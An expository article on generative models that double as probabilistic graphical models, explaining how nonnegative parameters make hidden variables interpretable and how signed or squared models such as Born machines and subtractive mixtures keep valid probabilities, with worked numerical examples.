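# Generative models readable as probabilistic graphical models: what nonnegative parameters gain and cost

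## What is a probabilistic graphical model, and how can a generative model be one?

A generative model is a model of the joint probability distribution that produced a set of data, and it can produce new samples of the same kind. Examples include image generators, language models, and much older and smaller models from statistics. A probabilistic graphical model is a joint distribution written as a product of small nonnegative factors, together with a graph that shows which variables depend directly on which. In most modern generative models, a neural network computes the probabilities, but its weights are not themselves probabilities. A few families of generative model are also graphical models, because every number in them is a probability or a nonnegative weight.

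### Likelihood and how to measure it

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. Training usually means raising the likelihood, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook treatment of generative modelling, puts the objective in its standard form, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) over $M$ data points:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p(x^{(m)})$$

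A lower NLL is better. Suppose a dataset holds four different records, each with three yes-or-no answers, and a model gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 2.079, so the NLL, their average, is 1.560 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that spreads its probability evenly over all eight possible records scores ln 8, or 2.079. A model that gives 1/4 to each of the four records scores 1.386, and no model can score lower on this dataset, because the NLL equals the entropy of the data plus a divergence that is never negative. However, this model gives every other record probability zero, so its NLL is infinite on any data that includes one.

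The NLL measures how well a model matches a distribution. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it from nats to bits, and dividing again by the number of variables gives bits per dimension. The first model above scores 1.560 / (3 × 0.693) = 0.75 bits per dimension, and the even spread scores 1. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes average log-likelihood as the de facto standard for comparing image models, but warns that a model with an excellent likelihood can still produce poor-looking samples, and that a model with a poor likelihood can produce good-looking ones.

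The model's outputs must be probabilities, so they must be nonnegative and sum to one over all possible inputs. The usual way to meet the second condition is to let the model output an unnormalised weight $W(x)$ and divide it by the total, $Z = \sum_x W(x)$, called the normaliser or partition function. With 30 binary variables, this sum has about a billion terms, and with 300 it has too many to add one by one. Most high-dimensional models built on neural networks have no shortcut for computing it, and many of the differences among generative models come from how they work around this sum.

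### Bayesian networks and hidden variables

The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into a product of conditional distributions. For three variables, $p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1,x_2)$. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, points out that one can also build a joint distribution by multiplying conditionals together, so long as the variables have some order. A Bayesian network is such a product in which each variable is conditioned on only a few of the earlier ones. Its graph has an arrow into each variable from the ones it is conditioned on.

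Take three binary variables: whether a patient has flu ($F$), a cough ($C$) and a fever ($T$). Arrows run from flu to cough and from flu to fever, so

$$P(F,C,T) = P(F)\,P(C \mid F)\,P(T \mid F)$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of patients have flu. Of those with flu, 80% cough and 70% have a fever. Of those without, 10% cough and 5% have a fever. These five numbers determine the model's whole distribution, while an unrestricted table of eight entries requires seven. With twenty symptoms instead of two, the model requires 41 numbers and the table requires 2,097,151.

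The missing arrow between cough and fever means the model assumes they are conditionally independent given flu. If it is known whether a patient has flu, learning about the cough does not change the chance of fever. Without that knowledge, the two symptoms are far from independent. In this model, 17% of patients cough and 11.5% have a fever. If the symptoms were independent, about 2% of patients would have both, but 6.05% do.

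Now suppose the records list only the symptoms. Flu is then a hidden variable, which is in the model but never in the data, and we get the probability of the data by summing over it: $P(C,T) = \sum_F P(F)\,P(C \mid F)\,P(T \mid F)$. The result is a mixture of two simple distributions, one with flu and one without. The symptoms are independent within each distribution but dependent in the mixture. We can also use the model to infer flu from the symptoms. For a patient with both symptoms, the probability of flu is 0.056 / 0.0605, or about 93%.

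*Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why a hidden variable is useful. To speed up generation, some language models predict several characters at once and treat them as independent. Asked for a capital of South Africa, with Cape Town and Pretoria equally likely, such a model can answer "Cretoria", because the choice of first letter doesn't affect the probabilities of the rest. A hidden variable that picks the city first and then the letters removes the problem.

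One hidden variable for a whole sequence is often too crude. A hidden Markov model has one at each position. Each hidden variable $H_i$ depends only on the one before it, and each observed variable $X_i$ depends only on the hidden variable at its own position:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_N) = \sum_{H_1,\dots,H_N} P(H_1)\,P(X_1 \mid H_1)\prod_{i=2}^{N} P(H_i \mid H_{i-1})\,P(X_i \mid H_i)$$

If each hidden variable has 10 possible values and the sequence has 100 positions, the sum runs over $10^{100}$ combinations. The formula can still be evaluated efficiently, and the reason is easier to see in a more general notation.

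### Two notations for a large sum of products

Physicists developed the first notation, the tensor network, to describe systems of many quantum particles. A tensor here is a table of numbers with any number of indices. The joint distribution of $N$ variables with $d$ values each is a table with $d^N$ entries, and a tensor network replaces it with many small tables joined by shared indices that one sums over. *Probabilistic Graphical Models and Tensor Networks* (Miller, Roeder and Bradley, 2021) gives the smallest case, a matrix that is the product of two thinner matrices with one shared index. The number of values a shared index can take is its bond dimension.

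In a chain, also known as a tensor train or matrix product state, each variable has its own table and each table shares an index with its two neighbours. Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*, write it as

$$W(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{N-1}} A_1^{\alpha_1}(x_1)\,A_2^{\alpha_1\alpha_2}(x_2)\cdots A_N^{\alpha_{N-1}}(x_N)$$

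where every $\alpha$ runs from 1 to the bond dimension $r$. Once the values of the $x$'s are fixed, each middle table is an $r \times r$ matrix and the whole formula is a product of matrices. For 30 binary variables and a bond dimension of 4, the chain has 912 entries, against 1,073,741,824 in the full table. A hidden Markov model becomes a chain of this kind if one multiplies the two conditional tables at each position into one, and its number of hidden states is then the bond dimension (the conversion also works in reverse when no entry is negative).

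A tree has the observed variables at its leaves and joins them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single table at the top. *Plastic Tensor Networks for Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Akamatsu, Harada and colleagues, 2025) uses binary trees in which every internal table has three indices, two pointing down and one up. A tree with $N$ leaves has $N-1$ such tables. A chain suits data with a natural order, such as text. In a balanced tree the path between any two variables is short, so distant pixels in an image can influence each other without going through hundreds of intermediate tables.

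The bond dimension limits both the number of entries and how much information one group of variables can carry about another. If the only link between two groups is a hidden variable with $r$ states, the limit is $\log_2 r$ bits. Adding states raises this limit, but trained models may not come near it. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained models with tree-shaped hidden structure on small crops of photographs. With 2,048 states per hidden variable, the limit was 11 bits. The models learned 3.62 bits on average, while Shao and Liu estimated that the data contained at least 8.37.

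The second notation, the probabilistic circuit, comes from computer science. A circuit is a graph of simple computations with three kinds of node. Input nodes hold distributions over single variables or small groups of variables, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take a weighted sum of their inputs. The flu model with flu hidden is a circuit with one sum node at the top, whose weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Below it are two product nodes, one for patients with flu and one for the rest, and each multiplies a distribution over cough by a distribution over fever. Every sum node in a circuit can likewise be read as a hidden variable whose states are the node's branches.

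Two conditions keep a circuit well behaved. Both concern the scope of a node, meaning the set of observed variables that feed into it.

- Smoothness: all the inputs of a sum node have the same scope.
- Decomposability: the inputs of a product node have no variable in common.

The flu circuit meets both conditions. Without decomposability, the total probability can differ from 1 even when every part is a proper distribution. For example, a product node that multiplies two fair-coin distributions over the same coin assigns 1/4 to heads and 1/4 to tails, for a total of 1/2. Without smoothness, the total can exceed 1. An equal mixture of a distribution over one coin and a distribution over a second coin sums to 2 over the four joint outcomes.

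A chain, a tree and a circuit each give a very large sum of products when multiplied out, with one product for each joint setting of the hidden variables. Grivas and colleagues use this to write a simple mixture, a hidden Markov model and a binary tree as circuits, which they swap in and out of the same language model. The circuit framework also covers graphical models of limited treewidth (a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree) and several older model families, as listed in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland, 2025).

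### Why chains and trees allow exact sums

In a chain each observed variable appears in exactly one table. The sum over that variable can therefore move inside the product and act on that table alone:

$$Z = \sum_{x_1,\dots,x_N} A_1(x_1)\,A_2(x_2)\cdots A_N(x_N) = \Big(\sum_{x_1}A_1(x_1)\Big)\Big(\sum_{x_2}A_2(x_2)\Big)\cdots\Big(\sum_{x_N}A_N(x_N)\Big)$$

The left side has $d^N$ terms. Computing the right side takes $N$ small sums and then a multiplication from left to right. This is roughly $N d r^2$ operations, so the work grows linearly with the number of variables. For the chain of 30 binary variables above, about a thousand operations replace a sum of a billion terms.

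The same step gives marginals, the probabilities of some of the variables with the others ignored. We sum over the ignored variables and set the rest to their observed values. A conditional probability is a ratio of two such results. In a tree, the computation starts at the leaves and moves up, using each table once. Akamatsu and colleagues sum out a variable by feeding in a vector of ones at its leaf.

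Peharz proves the general statement for circuits. The marginal of a mixture is the mixture of the marginals, and, given decomposability, the marginal of a product is the product of the marginals. One can therefore push a sum at the top node down through every layer to the input nodes, where it is trivial. In the flu circuit, setting both cough distributions to 1 gives the probability of fever, 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115. The computation time is linear in the number of edges in the circuit. This method is the sum-product algorithm, which is much older than the name "probabilistic circuit". *Pfaffian Circuits* (2011) describes it as one of the most ubiquitous algorithms in applications, and it has long been used for hidden Markov models under the name forward-backward.

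Loops make exact marginals harder to compute. If the tables form a square grid with $L$ rows, a sweep from left to right has to carry $L$ shared indices at once, so it must store $r^L$ numbers. For graphical models in general, computing exact marginals is NP-hard, and the running time of the standard exact methods grows exponentially with the treewidth.

Exact marginals are most clearly useful when data are missing. Peharz gives the example of a model that relates a medical quantity to 20 brain-activity measurements, two of which are missing for one patient because the sensors failed. A circuit sums out the two missing values exactly. Variational autoencoders, normalising flows and diffusion models have no comparable way to do this, although diffusion models produce much better images than circuits. Supporting exact marginals can make circuits very large, since some distributions that are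 compact as ordinary graphical models need an exponentially larger circuit.

### Keeping the output nonnegative

The sums above can be moved inside the products even when some table entries are negative or complex, but the output may then not be a probability. For example, if two hidden settings contribute 0.5 × 0.6 and −0.9 × 0.4, the model assigns an event a weight of −0.06. Glasser and colleagues note that it is unclear how to train a chain whose entries can be positive or negative while keeping all of its exponentially many outputs nonnegative.

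Neural networks usually avoid the problem by taking an exponential. That does not work here, because the exponential of a sum of products is no longer a small sum of products, and the sum for $Z$ can no longer be moved inside. Taking the absolute value fails for the same reason. Akamatsu and colleagues know of two methods that work in practice. The first requires every entry of every table to be nonnegative. The second leaves the entries unconstrained and squares the output, which is the same as multiplying the network by a second copy of itself, so the sums can still be computed exactly.

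When the entries are nonnegative, each value of a shared index is a state of a hidden variable and has a probability, as flu did above. A reader can therefore interpret the model from its parameters. In a squared model, contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Miller and colleagues show that treating a shared index as a hidden variable in such a model generally changes the distribution of the data.

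## How do nonnegative parameters make a model readable as probabilities?

A model is readable as a probabilistic graphical model if it meets three requirements:

- Each factor is a probability table or a table of nonnegative weights.
- Each missing edge in the graph means a conditional independence.
- Each state of a hidden variable has a probability given the data.

The flu model meets all of them with conditional probability tables, whose rows sum to 1. An undirected graphical model instead uses factors called potentials, whose entries can be any nonnegative numbers, and divides their product by the normaliser $Z$. A single entry is then a relative weight rather than a probability, so an entry of 6 gives a combination twice the weight that an entry of 3 would.

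The independences still hold after this loosening. In an undirected model, an edge joins any two variables that share a factor. If removing the variables in a set $C$ leaves no path between the sets $A$ and $B$, then fixing the values in $C$ splits the product of factors into a part that involves only $A$ and a part that involves only $B$, so $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$. The product also splits this way when factors are negative, but the two parts may then have negative entries, in which case they are not distributions.

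*Duality of Graphical Models and Tensor Networks* (Robeva and Seigal, 2017) shows that tensor networks and undirected models with discrete variables are two diagrams of the same object. The graphical model has a node for each variable, while the tensor network has a node for each table and an edge for each variable. Summing over a shared index in the network is the same operation as summing out a hidden variable in the model. When all the tables are nonnegative, one can therefore read a trained network as a graphical model without changing its numbers.

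### A two-by-two example

In a small example, two observed variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, share one index $h$, and each of the three has two values. The matrix $W$ has a row for each value of $x_1$ and a column for each value of $h$. The matrix $V$ has a row for each value of $h$ and a column for each value of $x_2$.

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad WV=\begin{pmatrix}6&10\\2&14\end{pmatrix}$$

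The entries of $WV$ sum to $Z = 32$. The total weight of $h=1$ is the sum of the first column of $W$ times the sum of the first row of $V$, or 4 × 4 = 16. The total for $h=2$ is also 16, so $p(h) = (0.5, 0.5)$. Dividing each column of $W$ by its sum gives $p(x_1 \mid h)$, which is (0.75, 0.25) for $h=1$ and (0.25, 0.75) for $h=2$. Dividing each row of $V$ by its sum gives $p(x_2 \mid h)$, which is (0.5, 0.5) for $h=1$ and (0, 1) for $h=2$. We can also infer $h$ from an observation. The weight of 10 for $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$ is the sum of 6 from $h=1$ and 4 from $h=2$, so $h=1$ has probability 0.6 and $h=2$ has probability 0.4.

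Now replace the second row of $V$ by (−0.5, 4.5). The product becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}5.5&10.5\\0.5&15.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry is still positive and the total is still 32, so this is a valid distribution over $x_1$ and $x_2$. However, $p(x_2 \mid h=2)$ is now (−0.125, 1.125). For the observation $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$, the values computed for the two hidden states are 4 and −3, which sum to 1 but have no meaning as probabilities.

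The problem is the choice of factors, because the same table also has a nonnegative factorisation. For example, let $h$ copy $x_1$. The first factor is then the identity matrix and the second is the table itself, which gives $p(x_2 \mid h)$ as about (0.34, 0.66) and (0.03, 0.97). In general, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse at a shared index leaves the network's output unchanged but can introduce or remove negative entries.

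Every nonnegative matrix of rank 2 has a nonnegative factorisation with two hidden states. The columns of such a matrix, drawn as arrows from the origin, all lie in one plane and have no negative coordinates, so they span a wedge. Two of the columns lie along the edges of the wedge, and every other column is a nonnegative combination of those two, so the edge columns can serve as the first factor. The argument fails from rank 3 upward, because a cone in three dimensions can have more than three edges. A nonnegative factorisation may also not be unique, which affects whether its hidden states can be trusted.

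### Hidden Markov models and chains

The same reading works for a long chain. Glasser and colleagues write the chain form of a hidden Markov model with these tables:

$$A_i^{jk}(l) = P(H_i=k \mid H_{i-1}=j)\;P(X_i=l \mid H_i=k)$$

The first table is $P(H_1=j)\,P(X_1=l \mid H_1=j)$, and the last table also sums over the final hidden state. Suppose there are two hidden states, the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and states 1 and 2 output symbol 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. For symbol 1, the middle table is the matrix with rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). The entry 0.72 is the probability that a chain in state 1 stays there and outputs symbol 1.

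The reverse direction is harder because each middle table in a general chain has a separate entry for every combination of left index, right index and symbol. For example, suppose a machine has two modes and a recorder logs only whether it has just changed mode. A chain with bond dimension 2 can describe this log because each symbol can depend on both the mode before and the mode after. The current mode alone doesn't determine the symbol.

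Glasser and colleagues solve this by splitting each table into a sum of simple products:

$$A_i^{jk}(l) = \sum_{s=1}^{r'} B_i^{js}\,C_i^{ls}\,D_i^{sk}$$

where all the new entries are nonnegative. This is a nonnegative canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. The new index $s$ becomes the hidden state at position $i$. $C_i$ gives its output probabilities, and multiplying $D_{i-1}$ by $B_i$ gives the transition table from the previous position. These are still unnormalised weights. To turn them into probabilities, one can work backward from the end of the chain, multiply each transition by the total weight of everything that can follow it, and divide each row by its sum.

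If the chain has bond dimension $r$ and each observed variable has $d$ values, the hidden Markov model needs at most $\min(dr, r^2)$ states. The bound comes from two constructions. The first uses one state for each pair of left and right indices, which takes $r^2$ states, and each state outputs symbols in the proportions in the table. The second uses one state for each pair of symbol and right index, which takes $dr$ states, each with a fixed output. For a chain of binary variables with bond dimension 10, the bound is 20 states.

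The recorder needs all four of the states that the bound allows for its table, one for each pair of previous and current mode. The table has four nonzero entries, and any single product that is nonzero at two of them is also nonzero at an entry that must be zero. The extra states are needed because the output depends on only one hidden variable in the standard graph. Glasser and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model with a different graph needs only $r$ states. In the recorder example, two states suffice if the output depends on both neighbouring hidden variables.

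### Trees

Akamatsu and colleagues apply the same decomposition to every three-index table in a nonnegative tree. It splits each table into three matrices joined by a new hidden variable, which has one state for each term in the decomposition. Every internal edge then carries two matrices, one from the table at each end. Multiplying them and normalising the product gives a transition matrix, so the result is a hidden Markov model on a tree.

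The tree is already a graphical model before the decomposition, with its shared indices as hidden variables and its tables as potentials. The decomposition adds a simpler description, in which each hidden variable passes its state to its neighbours with certain probabilities, but it can lose accuracy. An exact decomposition of a nonnegative 2 × 2 × 2 table may need up to four terms, and Akamatsu and colleagues point out that one with two terms may not exist. They used an approximate two-term decomposition in the one experiment where they recovered transition matrices from data.

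### Sum nodes as hidden variables

Sum nodes have been read as hidden variables since 2011, when Poon and Domingos introduced smooth and decomposable circuits with nonnegative weights under the name sum-product networks. Each branch of a sum node stands for one state of the hidden variable, and the branch's weight is the probability of that state. To make the variable explicit, one attaches a switch to each branch. Setting one switch to 1 and the rest to 0 selects a state, and setting them all to 1 is supposed to sum the variable out.

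Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, found a gap in this account. Suppose we add a second sum node to the circuit's flu branch, for two strains of the virus with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The probabilities of the symptoms are still correct, but the strain has no distribution for patients without flu, so the joint distribution of symptoms and hidden variables is incomplete. If we add up the circuit's output over all symptoms and both strains, the flu branch contributes 0.1. The other branch has no strain switches, so it contributes 0.9 for each strain, and the total is 1.9 instead of 1.

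Their remedy is to add a "twin" sum node to the branch without flu. It holds a dummy distribution over strains, such as a uniform one, which brings the total to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The choice of dummy weights doesn't affect the probabilities of the observed data. Peharz and colleagues prove that in the completed circuit, each original weight of a sum node is the conditional probability of a state, given that the hidden variables above select a path to that node. They also prove that each hidden variable, given those above it, is independent of everything neither above nor below it. The completed circuit is therefore a Bayesian network, with arrows to each hidden variable from the ones above it, and from it to the observed variables in its scope.

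The twin nodes can make the circuit much larger. In a chain of $K$ nested sum nodes, they require $K(K-1)/2$ extra edges. Peharz and colleagues treat the completed circuit mainly as a theoretical tool and advise against building it in most cases. The probability of a hidden state given the data comes from the original circuit. Write $R(x)$ for the output at the top, $S$ for a sum node, and $w_k$ and $C_k(x)$ for the weight and value of its branch $k$. Then

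$$P(\text{node reached, state } k \mid x) = \frac{1}{R(x)}\,\frac{\partial R(x)}{\partial S}\,w_k\,C_k(x)$$

One pass up the circuit computes the values, and one pass down computes all the derivatives. If both strains cause the same symptoms, a patient with a cough and a fever has the first strain with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.56 / 0.0605, or about 65%. The probability of the second strain is 28%, and the probability of no flu is the remaining 7%.

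The survey *Sum-product networks* (2020) shows that a sum node can represent an observed variable, rather than a hidden one, when each of its branches corresponds to one value of that variable. If the medical records listed flu as well as the symptoms, the top node of the flu circuit would represent the flu variable.

### Negative weights inside an exponent

Not every graphical model has nonnegative parameters. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network with a layer of observed binary units $v$ and a layer of hidden binary units $h$. Every observed unit connects to every hidden unit, and no two units in the same layer connect. Its joint distribution is

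$$p(v,h) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_n a_n v_n + \sum_k b_k h_k + \sum_{n,k} w_{nk} v_n h_k\Big)$$

The weights can have either sign, but each factor is the exponential of a weight, so it is positive. For instance, if $w_{nk} = -2$, the factor is about 0.14 when both units are on and 1 otherwise. A negative weight makes a combination less likely without subtracting probability. In the review *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Montúfar (2018) rewrites the same model with the positive parameters $\exp(w_{nk})$.

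The model meets all three requirements. Because it has no edges within a layer, the hidden units are independent given the observed ones, and the observed units are independent given the hidden ones. Given the data, hidden unit $k$ is on with probability $1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t = b_k + \sum_n w_{nk}v_n$. A readable model therefore needs nonnegative factors, but their logarithms can be negative.

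The normaliser is hard to compute exactly. Summing over the hidden units is easy and leaves a product with one factor per hidden unit, but the remaining sum over the observed units does not simplify in the same way. Either layer can be summed last, but with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, even the shorter sum has $2^{500}$ terms. *From Probabilistic Graphical Models to Generalized Tensor Networks for Supervised Learning* (Glasser, Pancotti and Cirac, 2020) represents each hidden unit as a chain with bond dimension 2. Multiplying the outputs of $K$ such chains gives a single chain with bond dimension $2^K$, which is far too large for the exact sums that work on smaller chains. In practice, training estimates the gradient by sampling.

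In *Learning Parts-based Representations with Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2013) restricted the weights in the exponent to be nonnegative as well. They did so because the features that an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine learns from faces usually cover the whole face, and their positive and negative weights partly cancel, so it is hard to tell which pixels matter. They expected a machine that could only add to learn separate parts, such as eyes and mouths.

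*Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, gives detailed results. Training imposed the constraint softly, by subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of each negative weight. On two sets of face photographs, the features became recognisable parts of faces. On handwritten digits, the number of hidden units in use levelled off at about 150 even when more were available, whereas the ordinary machine used all of its units. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 500 features from each method. It misclassified 1.40% of test digits with the nonnegative features and 1.38% with the ordinary ones. The error was 3.25% with features from nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates the data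 as a product of two nonnegative matrices.

These results show that the constraint made features simpler and barely hurt classification. The evidence that it made them more meaningful is weaker. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty partly by whether the parts seemed meaningful, and then presented the parts as a result. They also trained the model on news stories from 1998 and described the words in each feature as semantically coherent. But the list they labelled as the conflict with Iraq includes "jury" and "grand", and the one for India's nuclear tests includes "Arkansas".

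The comparison covered only features and prediction, so the effect on likelihood is unknown. Nonnegative weights probably lower it, because if every weight between the layers is nonnegative, no two observed units can be negatively correlated (by the FKG inequality). Real images have many negatively correlated pixels, since a pen stroke in one place often rules out a stroke in another. Nonnegative tables can represent negative correlation. For example, the table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) describes two variables that always differ.

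### Models that are readable in part

The restricted Boltzmann machine keeps its hidden variables but loses the exact normaliser, whereas a Born machine, the squared form of a tensor network, keeps the exact normaliser but loses the hidden variables. The example above can show numerically why a Born machine's shared indices are not hidden variables. If we use $W$ and the altered $V$, with its negative entry, as a Born machine, each outcome has two contributions, one for each value of $h$, and its weight is the square of their sum. If $h$ were a hidden variable with a definite value, the weight would be the sum of the two squares.

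| $x_1, x_2$ | Contributions of $h=1$ and $h=2$ | Square of the sum | Sum of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 6 and −0.5 | 30.25 | 36.25 |
| 1, 2 | 6 and 4.5 | 110.25 | 56.25 |
| 2, 1 | 2 and −1.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 2, 2 | 2 and 13.5 | 240.25 | 186.25 |
| Total | | 381 | 285 |

The Born machine gives the outcome $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ a probability of 0.07%. Treating $h$ as a hidden variable raises it to 2.2%. The difference comes from the cross terms, twice the product of the two contributions, which vanish when $h$ has a definite value. They also vanish when a measurement disturbs a quantum system, and physicists call this loss decoherence.

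Miller and colleagues propose removing the cross terms at only some of the shared indices, which are then called decohered. Decohering none of the indices leaves an ordinary Born machine, while decohering all of them gives an undirected graphical model whose potentials are the squared magnitudes of the original entries. Conversely, taking the square root of every potential in a graphical model gives a fully decohered Born machine. When only some indices are decohered, those indices are hidden variables with probabilities, and the rest are not. If the decohered indices separate the network into two parts, the observed variables in one part are independent of those in the other given the values of those indices.

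A modeller can therefore choose where a model should be readable, but the hidden variables obtained depend on how the tables are written as well as on which indices are decohered. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse at a shared index leaves a Born machine's distribution unchanged, but it can change the distribution that results from decohering that index.

Miller and colleagues tested a hybrid model on 8 × 8 black-and-white images of either horizontal bars or vertical stripes, flattened into sequences. Both the hybrid and the nonnegative model they compared it with had the graph of a hidden Markov model, with 2 to 32 hidden states. Each complex entry in the hybrid takes two real numbers, so to keep the comparison fair they gave the nonnegative model a second set of nonnegative tables and used a mixture of the two. The hybrid reached a lower NLL on held-out images and trained faster,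 by a margin that grew with the number of hidden states. The test favoured the hybrid, because the researchers chose images whose regular stripes suit cancellation between positive and negative terms. Training lasted only 30 passes with one update each, so some of the gap in NLL may reflect faster learning and could shrink with longer training.

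## How can a model use negative parameters and still give valid probabilities?

A model can subtract as long as its output never falls below zero. For example, one can build a ring-shaped distribution on a plane from a wide Gaussian bump by subtracting a narrow one from its middle. If $r$ is the distance from the centre, the function

$$c(r) = e^{-r^2/8} - e^{-r^2/2}$$

is zero at the centre, peaks at a distance of about 1.9 and then fades. A mixture that can only add needs many small Gaussians placed around the ring. However, the subtraction leaves no margin for error. If the narrow bump has weight −1.1 instead of −1, the function is −0.1 at the centre and no longer describes a distribution.

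This case is easy to check because the centre is the worst point. *Subtractive Mixture Models via Squaring* (Loconte, Sladek and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers derived similar constraints for mixtures of Gaussians and of Weibull distributions. Each family of components needs its own constraint, and for some families a closed formula may not exist.

### Why nobody can simply check the output

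Agarwal and Bläser (2024), in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits*, distinguish two kinds of validity. When a circuit's weights are all nonnegative, its validity is syntactic, which means that one can confirm it by looking at the weights. With negative weights, validity is semantic. It depends on the circuit's outputs for all possible inputs, so the designer has to guarantee it some other way. They show that deciding whether a given signed circuit is valid is computationally hard. They also give rules for combining signed circuits already known to be valid, such as multiplying two circuits that share no variables.

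The same problem arises for chains. In *Matrix product operators and states*, Kliesch, Gross and Eisert (2014) proved that when a chain uses the same signed table at every position, checking for negative outputs at a fixed length is NP-hard. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such chain, whether a negative output appears at some length. This second result holds even for ordinary probability tables with binary variables and a bond dimension of 42.

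Their proof uses a puzzle called the Post correspondence problem. Each type of domino has one string on top and another on the bottom, and the player has an unlimited supply of several types. The player must lay dominoes in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. Suppose one type has "a" above "ab" and another has "ba" above "a". Laying the first and then the second gives "aba" on both lines. Some sets of dominoes have no solution, and no algorithm can determine for every set whether a solution exists.

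The puzzle becomes a chain when the variable at each position specifies the domino there and each line is read as a base-3 number, with "a" as the digit 1 and "b" as the digit 2. A chain with bond dimension 6 can square the difference between the two numbers and subtract 1. For the first domino alone, the numbers are 1 and 5, so the output is 15. For the solution, both numbers are 16, so the output is −1. The output is negative only when the two numbers are equal, so a negative output exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

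A negative output is quick to confirm once found, and *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) uses this to show that the fixed-length problem is NP-complete. It is difficult to show that no output is negative. Kliesch and colleagues point out that an approximate check would be enough in practice. They prove that the problem stays NP-hard if the tolerance shrinks exponentially with the length, but leave open whether a looser tolerance makes it easy.

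These are worst-case results, and a particular chain may be easy to check. Training is still a problem because it changes the parameters thousands of times, and Kliesch and colleagues note that any change to a signed table can make some output negative.

### Born machines

The usual solution is to square the output, as a Born machine does. Its name comes from the Born rule in quantum mechanics, which gives the probability of a measurement result as the squared magnitude of a real or complex number called an amplitude. For a chain, Glasser and colleagues write

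$$W(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \Big|\sum_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{N-1}} A_1^{\alpha_1}(x_1)\,A_2^{\alpha_1\alpha_2}(x_2)\cdots A_N^{\alpha_{N-1}}(x_N)\Big|^2$$

where the entries of the tables can be negative or complex. However training changes them, the output cannot be negative.

In *Probabilistic Modeling with Matrix Product States*, Stokes and Terilla (2019) explain the rule with elementary linear algebra. The amplitudes of all possible records form a vector of length 1, so their squares sum to 1 and form a distribution. Any distribution can be written this way by taking the square root of each probability and giving it either sign. For four records with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the amplitudes are ±0.707, ±0.5, ±0.354 and ±0.354, which gives 16 real vectors for the same distribution. A Born machine needs to represent only one of them, and some choices of sign may allow a much smaller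 bond dimension than others.

The normaliser is the sum of all the squared amplitudes, which is the squared length of the vector before scaling. To compute it, one places two copies of the chain side by side and sums over each observed variable in both copies at once. The left-to-right sweep now carries an $r \times r$ matrix instead of a list of $r$ numbers:

$$M_i = \sum_{x_i} A_i(x_i)^{\dagger}\, M_{i-1}\, A_i(x_i)$$

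The dagger means transposing the matrix and conjugating any complex entries. The sweep takes roughly $2Ndr^3$ multiplications. For 30 binary variables and a bond dimension of 4, this is about 8,000 multiplications, compared with about 1,000 operations for a nonnegative chain.

Born machines also describe some quantum computers. Suppose a circuit has $D$ layers of gates, and every gate acts on two neighbours in a line of quantum particles with $d$ levels each. Glasser and colleagues show that the circuit's measurement results follow a Born machine with bond dimension below $d^{D+1}$.

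### Squared mixtures

Squaring works for continuous variables too. Loconte and colleagues take $K$ functions $c_i$ with weights $w_i$ of any sign and square their weighted sum:

$$c^2(x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^K w_i c_i(x)\Big)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^K\sum_{j=1}^K w_i w_j\, c_i(x)\,c_j(x)$$

The pair $(i,j)$ gives the same product as $(j,i)$, so the expansion has $K(K+1)/2$ distinct components. Their weights are not free, since all of them come from the same $K$ numbers. For the ring, squaring two Gaussians gives three components:

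$$c^2(r) = e^{-r^2/4} - 2e^{-5r^2/8} + e^{-r^2}$$

The normaliser is the sum of the integrals of these components. The integral of $e^{-ar^2}$ over the plane is $\pi/a$, so $Z = \pi(4 - 3.2 + 1) = 1.8\pi$. Because the function is squared, a weight of −1.1 on the narrow bump also gives a valid density. The unnormalised density is then 0.01 at the centre and falls to exactly zero on a circle of radius 0.5, where the unsquared function changes sign.

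The method requires that the product of any two components has an integral that one can compute, as it does for Gaussians. The components do not have to be distributions themselves, so Loconte and colleagues also use splines, which are smooth curves made from polynomial pieces. Training minimises the average NLL,

$$\ln Z - \frac{2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln |c(x^{(m)})|$$

With $K = 100$ components, computing $Z$ requires 5,050 integrals. But $Z$ depends only on the parameters, so it needs to be computed just once per training batch. The work for each record grows only linearly with $K$.

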